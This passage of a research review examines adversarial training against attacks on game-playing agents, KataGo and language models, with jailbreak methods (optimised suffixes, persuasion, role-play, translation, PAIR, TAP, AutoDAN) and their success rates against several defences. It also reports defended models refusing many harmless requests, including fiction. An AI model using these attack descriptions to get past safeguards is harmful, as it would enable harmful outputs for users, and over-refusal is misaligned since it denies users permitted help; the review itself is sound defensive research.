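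Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features that helped against the normal blocker but that the adversary could manipulate. If so, some loss may be unavoidable. Unsuitable training settings could also be the cause, but this is somewhat less likely because Gleave and colleagues repeated their search over settings such as the learning rate for the retraining and got similar results. They do not report trying other proportions of normal and adversarial games.

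### New adversaries for the repaired runner

Gleave and colleagues then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. In slides for a talk, they report a win rate of 88% against a retrained runner but don't specify which version. This runner won only 12% of its games against the new adversary, whereas an owner who had tested it only against the original adversary would have expected it to win about 89%.

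The new adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original adversary won without contact. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust, because confusing it is no longer enough to beat it. The runner may be more robust to attacks that depend on confusion, but its results against the strongest known adversary did not improve, and those results matter most when opponents can choose how to attack.

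The tripping adversary also beat the original runner in 76% of games, so that runner was already vulnerable to tripping. Retraining probably removed the weakness that was easiest to find and left another one. The adversary's higher win rate against the retrained runner, 88%, doesn't show that retraining made the runner easier to trip, because the adversary had trained against that runner and would do better against it. A fair test of negative transfer would use tripping adversaries trained separately against each runner.

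### How strong the evidence for forgetting is

The forgetting result is based on very little data. OpenAI had released only one trained runner for You Shall Not Pass, and the paper's text reports retraining results only for that game. Gleave and colleagues list further limits in their slides: all the victims were trained through self-play, all the games came from one collection, and the adversary's actions had a fairly simple effect on what the victim observed.

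Later papers add little direct evidence. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues retrained victims against adversaries from a stronger attack method. According to Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, this could also protect the victims from adversaries produced by weaker methods. But the experiment did not test whether the retrained victims could withstand an adaptive attack, in which new adversaries are trained against them.

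Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that retraining against one strong attack can worsen a victim's performance against other attacks. They cite Gleave and colleagues for this and do not test it themselves. Gleave and colleagues found that the retrained runner did worse against a normal opponent, meaning that it had forgotten some ordinary play. They did not show that it became more vulnerable to a second attack it had previously resisted. The experiments with images make the warning plausible, but this evidence does not establish it for games.

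### Repeating the repair

If an owner retrains an agent against each new adversary, the agent can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The victim wins if the coins match, and the adversary wins if they differ. Even a victim that starts with a nearly equal mix of heads and tails ends up switching between always heads and always tails.

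Guo and colleagues also retrained the two players alternately for ten rounds in four games, including the strategy game StarCraft II, a simulated version of Pong and You Shall Not Pass. The players did not reach a stable pair of policies in any game. Each round used only the latest opponent, so the experiment provides little evidence about repeated retraining that includes earlier adversaries and normal play.

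Anyone who keeps all the old adversaries can check whether the latest victim still beats them, but this does not test it against adversaries that nobody has trained yet.

### Exploitability and the speed of learning

Liu and colleagues argue that the trainer should aim to improve the victim's result against the best possible adversary. They measure that result by exploitability:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V\big(\pi_\nu,\; (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{\pi}_\alpha + \epsilon\,\pi_\alpha\big)$$

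π_ν is the victim's policy, π_α is the adversary's and π̂_α is the opponent's normal policy. V is the victim's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The attack budget, ε, is the probability that the attacker controls the opponent at each timestep. If ε is 1, the attacker has full control, as in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues, while if ε is 0.3, the opponent follows its normal policy 70% of the time. Lower exploitability is better.

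Suppose a victim plays heads 60% of the time in matching pennies, where it scores 1 if the pennies match and −1 if they don't. An adversary with full control plays tails, so the victim scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and has an exploitability of 0.2. If the owner fully retrains the victim against this adversary, the victim always plays tails and its exploitability rises to 1. If the owner only reduces how often the victim plays heads to 55%, its exploitability falls to 0.1.

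This is why Liu and colleagues train the two players at different speeds. Exploitability has no simple formula that a trainer could differentiate, because computing it means finding the best adversary first. But once the trainer has that adversary, it can hold the adversary fixed and compute which small change to the victim would help most. In the simplest version of their method, each round has two steps:

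1. Train the adversary until it is the best possible response to the current victim.
2. Change the victim slightly in the direction that improves its result against that adversary.

Finding the best response in every round takes a lot of compute. A less compute-intensive version updates both players in small steps but gives the adversary a much higher learning rate, so that it stays close to the best response while the victim changes slowly. If both learn at the same speed, the victim adapts to an adversary that has not caught up with its latest changes, and the two can cycle through strategies without settling.

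Liu and colleagues prove that the average exploitability over training gets within any chosen margin of the lowest possible value. The proof applies only to policies that store a separate probability for every action in every situation, which is impossible in complicated games, so it does not cover the neural networks in their experiments. It can also require extremely small learning rates. With the method that needs less compute, making the margin ten times smaller reduces the adversary's learning rate by a factor of 10,000 and the victim's by a factor of 100 million.

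The first test of the method used Kuhn poker, a simplified card game in which a computer can find the best response by searching the possible lines of play. Victims that trained against this exact best response reached the lowest exploitability, and their results varied least. The version that needs less compute came close when the adversary learned sufficiently faster than the victim, and it did better than training both at the same speed.

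In Robosumo, where many-legged robots wrestle, no such search is possible, so Liu and colleagues used the version that needs less compute. After training the victims, they trained new attackers against them. The attacker's score below is its win rate plus half its tie rate, so a lower score is better for the victim.

| Budget used to train the victim | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
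|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training at full budget reduced the score of an attacker with full control from 0.90 to 0.50. In a match between identical robots, an attacker can score 0.50 on average by copying the victim's policy, so no defence can hold the best attacker below 0.50. The true exploitability could still be higher, because these attackers trained for only 20 million timesteps and longer training might find a weakness.

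These scores come from attackers trained against the finished victims, unlike the tests of the repaired runner against its original adversary. Every defended victim did better than the undefended one at every budget. However, defended victims did less well against budgets they had not trained for. The victim trained at 0.3 was the best against attackers with that budget but much weaker under full control. Against attackers with a budget of 0.3, the victim trained at 1.0 scored six points lower than the one trained for that budget. The scores exclude matches in which the opponent behaves normally throughout, so they do not show whether the defence harmed ordinary play.

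### Searching for an equilibrium

Guo and colleagues propose PATROL, a method that looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy gives a player the best result it can guarantee. PATROL trains several policies for each player and updates each one against the strongest opposing policy.

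Guo and colleagues' method did not weaken ordinary play. They matched their agents against publicly released agents, which had not been trained to exploit them. The table gives the released agents' win rates in each of the two roles, so lower is better for the agents being tested.

| Game | Against self-play agents | Against PATROL agents |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 28% and 38% | 13% and 32% |
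| Kick and Defend | 52% and 50% | 12% and 30% |
| Sumo Humans | 26% and 52% | 14% and 21% |
| Sumo Ants | 25% and 22% | 24% and 21% |
| Pong | 54% and 52% | 48% and 47% |

PATROL's agents did better in all ten comparisons, though the difference was tiny for the ant-like wrestlers. In most games, new adversaries also won less often against PATROL's agents than against self-play agents. On average, the new adversaries did no better against PATROL's agents than the opponents PATROL had already trained, whereas adversaries trained against self-play agents did better than those agents' usual opponents.

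These results are evidence against a general trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance in games. A policy close to the equilibrium should do reasonably well against everyone, including normal opponents. The loss that Gleave and colleagues saw may therefore come from retraining a policy against a single adversary rather than from robustness itself. But PATROL took about 1.8 times as long to train as self-play, and some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

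PATROL guarantees a player only the equilibrium result, which can be poor in an unbalanced game. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two PATROL players won only 24% of games against the other. The proof assumes a pool of policies large enough that the strongest one in it is the best possible opponent, but the main experiments used two policies per player. The proof is also for games in which both players move at once, so it would not apply to Go.

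### Training against a population of opponents

Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier repairs had failed because the victim trained against too few kinds of adversary. Retraining against one adversary might just move the victim to another policy with a different weakness. They tested whether training against many opponents from the start would make the victim harder to exploit.

The method trains n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. It alternates between training all the opponents against a fixed victim and training the victim against all of them. Every player gets the same amount of training, so the total is n + 1 times what the victim alone would need.

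In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a light beam. Victims trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps were vulnerable on average to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million, though some victims were much harder to beat. Czempin and Gleave then trained victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the first successful attack. The adversary needed almost twice as long against victims trained with 80 opponents as against self-play victims.

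The defender used far more training to create this delay than the attacker needed to overcome it. Training a victim and 80 opponents for 25 million timesteps each takes about 2 billion timesteps in total, while the attacker needed fewer than 15 million extra timesteps.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average performance got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the experiment. This gives a self-play agent little protection, however, because an attacker can stop training early and keep the version that worked.

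Small populations were enough in Simple Push, a game in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The standard attack failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages. The messages did not affect the rules or the score, and an ideal player would have ignored them, but with 50 possible messages the adversary could confuse the aggressor.

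Training against just two opponents made the aggressor significantly more robust, and populations of up to 16 gave no clear further benefit. Under attack, the population-trained aggressor did about as well as a self-play aggressor against its normal opponent. Adversaries with twice as much training as the victim could still outperform it, but not by much. Czempin and Gleave think the population size needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how much information the players observe. If so, population training could require a manageable amount of compute even in some visually complicated games.

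These experiments all train new agents from scratch, so they do not measure how retraining changes an existing agent. For that case, Czempin and Gleave describe a method that Kuutti and colleagues developed for self-driving cars in 2021. It fine-tunes the driving policy against several adversaries at once, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. Without the penalty, the car might learn to survive hostile drivers but drive badly among ordinary ones.

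## Experiments with language models trained on one kind of jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as one for help with a cyberattack. Training a model on one kind of jailbreak usually gives it some resistance to other kinds, and researchers have seldom found that it makes another attack more effective. A more common side effect is that the model refuses too many harmless requests. Companies also protect commercial assistants against jailbreaks, but the main controlled experiments use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than current commercial ones.

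### Jailbreaks and refusal training

Jailbreaks fall into several families. Optimised-suffix attacks use a program to search for a string of text, often meaningless to a person, that makes a harmful answer most likely when added to the end of the request. The best-known search method, GCG, uses the model's gradients. Persuasion attacks reword the request and give the model reasons to help. Role-play attacks set the request in a story or ask the model to act as a character. Translation attacks translate the request into a language, such as Zulu, in which the model refuses less reliably. Some automated methods search for any wording that works. PAIR and TAP have a second language model rewrite the request in response to the target model's replies, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

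Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe the usual training objective, which in simplified form is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid \hat{x})\;+\;\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \hat{x})\;-\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here x̂ is a harmful request altered by an attack, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives a particular reply. The first term makes a refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with prompt x and reply y. Without it, the model can reduce the loss by refusing everything. The third term is a form of replay, so most of these experiments are not naive retraining.

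An attack on a language model succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. Researchers measure helpfulness with tests such as MT-Bench, in which another model scores the quality of a model's conversation out of 10, and XSTest, which counts how many of 250 harmless requests a model answers. Many of these requests sound harmful, like a question about how to "kill" a computer process, so a model may refuse them.

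### R2D2: training on suffixes

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks and defences, introduced R2D2, a training method that uses only GCG suffixes. GCG takes about 20 minutes to attack one request on a model with 7 billion parameters, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 requests with attack suffixes and improves the suffixes during training. Each training step takes eight requests from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on them against the model's current weights, and trains the model on the results. R2D2 replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the suffixes varied.

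The table compares the R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, an ordinary chat model that started from the same pretrained weights. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| Persuasion | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 had a lower rate than Zephyr in all sixteen tests, so there was no sign of negative transfer. But its protection was weak against PAIR and TAP, the attacks least like the suffixes used in training. The comparison was also unlikely to reveal negative transfer, because Zephyr answered about two thirds of the harmful requests without any attack and so had little robustness to lose.

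*HarmBench*, which first measured R2D2's helpfulness, reports an MT-Bench score of 6.0, against 6.5 for a chat version of Mistral 7B, and concludes that the training preserved general performance. Zephyr is a closer comparison because it shares R2D2's training code. Xhonneux and colleagues report scores of 5.74 for R2D2 and 7.28 for Zephyr, a gap about three times as large.

Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as the harmful ones in *HarmBench*. Zephyr answered all of them, while R2D2 answered only 42.5%. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. It had apparently learned to refuse requests for their blunt style as well as for their harmful content.

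Standard knowledge tests had not revealed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user. With the template, R2D2 refused to answer 308 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and Zephyr refused none.

### Continuous perturbations

A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues use gradients to find a small change to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely, much as PGD changes the colour values of an image. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, so an attacker who can only type prompts could not use them. However, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) points out that PGD finds changes to embeddings quickly, whereas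 searching for strong jailbreak prompts takes a lot of computation.

The next table shows attack success rates and the share of the 40 harmless requests that each model answered, before and after training on continuous perturbations. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
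| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

Although the models never trained on a text jailbreak, they became much more resistant to adversarial suffixes. Fine-tuning without the perturbations had almost no effect on GCG's success rate, so the gain came from the perturbations and not simply from more safety training. The gain did not carry over consistently to PAIR, and every model's MT-Bench score fell.

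Phi-3-Mini's over-refusal was largely avoidable. Xhonneux and colleagues trained another copy without ordinary conversations, using a loss that penalizes it for moving far from the original model's predictions. This version was more robust than the first, as GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all failed against it on every request. It also answered 90% of the harmless requests, compared with 65% for the first version.

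### Persuasion alone, and mixed training

*MixAT* (2025) includes the most direct test of training on one kind of text jailbreak. Four models were trained only on persuasion attacks and ordinary conversations, then tested against several other attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in per cent, on 40 harmful requests before and after training. The last row counts a request if any of the attacks, or the plain request without an attack, produced a harmful answer, so it equals 100 minus the union accuracy.

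| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 87.5 → 2.5 | 45 → 2.5 | 57.5 → 10 | 60 → 35 |
| TAP | 85 → 5 | 47.5 → 15 | 75 → 27.5 | 87.5 → 80 |
| PAIR | 97.5 → 15 | 67.5 → 22.5 | 82.5 → 50 | 97.5 → 92.5 |
| AutoDAN | 90 → 2.5 | 22.5 → 10 | 37.5 → 0 | 17.5 → 55 |
| GCG suffixes | 85 → 55 | 47.5 → 52.5 | 70 → 67.5 | 70 → 80 |
| Written by people | 100 → 57.5 | 82.5 → 40 | 100 → 2.5 | 100 → 100 |
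| At least one | 100 → 77.5 | 90 → 70 | 100 → 85 | 100 → 100 |

Persuasion training generally helped against other attacks that reword the request but did little against suffix attacks. Continuous training had nearly the opposite effect. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's, which rewords the request, at 70%.

The largest model shows the clearest negative transfer. AutoDAN succeeded on 7 of the 40 requests before training and on 22 afterwards. Repeated AutoDAN runs on Zephyr models agreed within one request, so chance in the attack probably doesn't explain the rise of 15. Chance in the training is harder to rule out, because the three smaller models all became more resistant to AutoDAN. The largest model also barely learned to resist persuasion, the attack it was trained against, which suggests that its training run went badly. The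 increases under GCG, two requests for Llama 3 and four for the largest model, could easily be chance.

*MixAT* proposes adding continuous perturbations to persuasion prompts in about half the training batches and to plain harmful requests in the rest. This method removed the negative transfer. AutoDAN failed on all 40 requests against the large model, and GCG succeeded on 7.5%. But over-refusal was much worse. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, then the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

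| Model | Original | Persuasion only | Continuous only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 / 98.8 | 77.5 / 94.0 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 15 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 / 98.0 | 70 / 84.4 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 25 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 / 99.2 | 85 / 71.6 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 15 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.0 | 82.5 / 42.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 |

Three of the four models refused more than half of the harmless requests after mixed training, although their scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Continuous training caused about as many refusals in most models but left them vulnerable to far more attacks, so greater robustness does not fully explain the refusals.

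Small differences in these figures mean little because results vary widely between runs. Three Zephyr models given the same mixed training with different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests. Three runs of PAIR against one continuously trained model succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time.

### CHASE: one fixed attack or free search

If a model learns the peculiarities of the jailbreaks it trains on, a less predictable source of jailbreaks might protect it more broadly. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested this in June 2026. Their attacker is a language model that rewrites harmful requests. They gave it no examples of jailbreaks and let it discover what works through reinforcement learning, with the reward

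$$R = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

The reward is zero if the target refuses (r = 1). Otherwise (r = 0), it depends on how specific (s) and convincing (c) the answer is, and on how well it fulfils the original request (I), each scored from 0 to 1. Multiplying by I prevents the attacker from earning a high reward by simply turning a harmful request into a harmless one. The harmless request will get a detailed answer, perhaps with s and c both at 0.9, but I will be close to zero and so will the reward.

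Markasserithodi and colleagues then trained a defender, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages:

1. Reinforcement learning used about 800 harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. The defender earned nothing for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with a bonus for a well-explained refusal.
2. Supervised fine-tuning used the best refusals that the defender had produced, supplemented by ones from another model, and mixed them with refusals of the original requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones.

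The second stage was necessary because this form of reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same prompt. When the defender complied every time, all the replies scored zero and gave it nothing to learn from. After the first stage, it refused only 48% of the rewrites.

For comparison, they repeated the training with prompts from PAIR in place of the attacker's rewrites. The base model, training settings and tests stayed the same. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. The requests came from the BeaverTails and JailbreakBench benchmarks.

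| Attack and benchmark | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on free search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.195 | 0.565 |
| TAP, BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.310 |
| TAP, JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.434 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN, BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| AutoDAN, JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.128 |
| Persuasion, BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.241 |
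| Persuasion, JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.298 |
| Translation, BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Translation, JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.115 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

The defender trained on free search cut the mean score across five attacks by 43.2%, although it had trained on none of them. The PAIR-trained defender cut it by 28.6%, but one of the five attacks was PAIR. On the other four, the free-search defender cut the mean score by about 51% and the PAIR-trained defender by about 9%. Training on PAIR worked much better against PAIR itself.

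The PAIR-trained defender's gains mostly did not transfer to other attacks. Its scores under TAP and AutoDAN improved somewhat, and its score under persuasion on BeaverTails rose by a negligible 0.005.

Translation on JailbreakBench is the exception, because both defenders did worse there than the original model. Markasserithodi and colleagues call the rise from 0.040 to 0.115 minor and say that the answers contained negligible actionable content, but the average is low mostly because the defender refused most requests. Its refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%, so it answered almost three times as many of the translated requests, and its answers still scored about 0.5 on average. Both defenders show a similar rise, so the training procedure is a more likely cause than the choice of jailbreaks. Markasserithodi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning slightly weakened the model's safety behaviour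 in other languages. On BeaverTails, the translation score fell slightly.

They conclude that free search finds basic techniques that many jailbreaks share. The comparison shows that the source of the training attacks matters a lot, at least for this one base model. It doesn't show that free search is necessary, because free search was compared with only a single attack family. Training on a mixture of PAIR, persuasion, role-play and suffixes might have protected the model just as broadly.

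### How a model can answer every ordinary prompt and still lose helpfulness

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 and it answered only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. These results are compatible because the three tests measure different things.

The 100 prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and few of them look like jailbreaks. The helpful answers used in fine-tuning came from the same collection, so the defender had been trained to answer this kind of prompt. XSTest uses harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. The defender answered 96% of its questions about public figures and 76% of its requests for definitions, but 24% of requests that used figurative language, 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those set in harmless contexts such as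 games and stories.

MT-Bench measures the quality of answers, so a model can lose points without refusing anything. The largest losses were in maths, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from text held up well. Refusing fiction is unlikely to explain the lower maths scores, so the training probably also made some answers worse. Markasserithodi and colleagues expected to preserve helpfulness by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of additional ones. But the additional weights affect every answer, and freezing the rest did not prevent the loss.

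They argue that refusing fiction is a strength as well as a drawback, because role-play is so common in real jailbreaks, and cite a survey in which 98% of jailbreaks in circulation used some kind of pretence. The trade-off may be reasonable for a customer-service assistant, but it would make the model nearly useless to a novelist. The refusals also resemble R2D2's problem with blunt requests, because in each case the model learned to avoid a feature that was common in its training attacks but also occurs in harmless prompts.

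### Latent-space training and scaling studies

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, attack the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes between its input and its answer. They first measure how hidden states differ on average between harmful and harmless requests. During training, they subtract part of that difference from the hidden state of a harmful request:

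$$\hat{H} = H - \lambda\, M \odot D$$

H is the hidden state, D is the average difference and λ sets the strength of the attack. M keeps only the positions where the difference is most consistent. For example, if H = (2, 5), D = (1.5, 0.2), M = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new state is (0.5, 5). The change makes the hidden state for a harmful request more like that for a harmless one, as a successful jailbreak does. The model is then trained to refuse the request anyway.

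The training used no text jailbreaks, so all five test attacks were new to the model. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.6% and PAIR's from 62.4% to 17.0%. The other three attacks also succeeded less often, and scores on two tests of knowledge rose. None of the attacks became more effective on the other three models either.

Over-refusal still increased. After training, Llama 3 refused 26.2% of 130 harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 10.0%. (Another table in the paper gives the final figure as 36.2%.) The rate doubled on Mistral 7B, from 22.5% to 45.0%, and rose from 13.1% to 33.1% on Gemma 7B. It barely changed on Qwen2 7B, but that model remained vulnerable to most PAIR attacks. These results were obtained with a correction step that shifts the hidden states of suspicious but harmless requests back towards those of ordinary ones. Without this step, Llama 3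 refused 52.3% and Mistral 83.1%.

The protection also varied between collections of test requests. The strongest test attack, which searches for effective prompt templates and suffixes, succeeded against the trained Llama 3 on 13.8% of requests from *HarmBench* but on 63.0% of those from AdvBench.

The evidence that training against one attack transfers harmlessly to others is stronger when the attacks belong to the same family. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues trained models of several sizes against GCG, gradually increasing the search from 8 rounds to 64. Every size also became more resistant to a 128-round search. Training on suffixes of random tokens helped against GCG too, especially in smaller models. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so training on any unexpected suffix helps them. These results suggest that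 owners can train on a version of a suffix attack that is weaker or needs less compute, but they don't show whether the same is true of persuasion or role-play.

### Attacks rebuilt against the retrained model

Researchers tested R2D2, continuous training, *MixAT*, CHASE and latent-space training against some attack methods that were not used in training. When they run GCG or PAIR against the retrained model itself, the test is also adaptive in a limited sense, because the search fits new prompts to that model but is not tailored to how the defence works.

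Even this limited adaptation makes attacks much more successful. In one *MixAT* experiment, prompts that PAIR had written against the original Zephyr succeeded against a continuously trained version 15% of the time, while prompts written against the trained version itself succeeded 55% of the time. GCG's success rate against the persuasion-trained model rose from 20% to 47.5% when the search ran on that model. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that none of JailbreakBench's stored PAIR prompts worked on their defender, but when they ran PAIR against it, the defender refused only 11% of the requests.

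*MixAT* normally generates its attacks during training, using the model's current weights. In a version that prepared them all in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3. A model owner who retrains on stored jailbreaks from an incident may therefore get much less protection than these experiments suggest.

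Markasserithodi and colleagues also ran a more demanding adaptive test, in which they trained their attacker further against the hardened defender. The attacker obtained answers more often than before, but they were less harmful, and its average score fell from 0.47 to 0.24. After two more rounds of training both sides, the defender's mean score under the five other attacks was 0.115, or 76% below the original model's. The score for the translation attack on JailbreakBench remained at 0.104, well above its starting value. The MT-Bench and over-refusal results come from the first round, so the effect of the later rounds on either is unclear.

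The best evidence that retraining need not create new weaknesses comes from a much narrower task, rejecting story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to do this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, first by hand and later with a tool that suggested wording changes. Another round used automatic paraphrases of their successful attacks. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on all the data so far. Attacks made up only about 11% of the final training set, and the rest was ordinary story text.

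Contractors then attacked each classifier without knowing which one they had. With the tool, they needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final one. Classifiers trained only on the earlier kinds of attack also took longer to fool with the tool, so some of the protection transferred to a new method.

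Ziegler and colleagues also took the attacks that had beaten the final classifier and tried them on earlier versions. The attacks worked nearly as well, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses existed before the retraining.

Ordinary performance did not measurably change. On about 100,000 new story excerpts, each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. The original wrongly rejected 25.5% of the harmless excerpts and the final one 24.5%. These high rates reflect a deliberately cautious threshold. It had little effect on story quality because the system, unlike a chat assistant that refuses a harmless question, could generate another continuation after each rejection.

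The contractors were not the strongest possible attackers. They tended to submit borderline cases against the more robust classifiers. The researchers used the same tool and found examples with direct and obvious injuries.

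## Deployed systems retrained after an attack was found

The experiments so far mostly used small or purpose-built models, and the experimenters chose the attacks. Records of deployed systems cover full-size models whose owners had a practical reason to retrain them. An attack on an assistant may leak a user's private emails, and outsiders keep looking for new attacks after each repair. But these records seldom include a control, such as a copy of the system that received the same further training without the attack, and companies choose which results to publish.

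The Go program KataGo is unusually well documented because its developer has released versions from throughout its training and outside researchers have attacked several of them.

### How KataGo lost to a weak player

KataGo, an open-source program, learned Go mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

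Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which played about as well as before. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness.

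In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. A human player would see the danger and capture the small group inside the ring first. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but with this cyclic attack it beat the 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move and in 72% at ten million.

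### The repair and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Go players online found more examples, which he added, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The other games continued as before, so this was retraining with replay. KataGo played both sides from the added positions and never trained against the adversary itself.

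Wang and colleagues tested the version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the December 2023 and May 2024 versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and estimate that both play better than any human at just 64 visits.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
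| May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | The cyclic adversary from the December test | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | The gift adversary from the December test | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

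The repair worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version even though KataGo searched very little. However, it failed against adversaries fine-tuned to beat the repaired program. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues say that fine-tuning raised the cyclic adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They don't say how much search KataGo used in that test, and the win rates they list for searches of 4,096 visits or more are lower.

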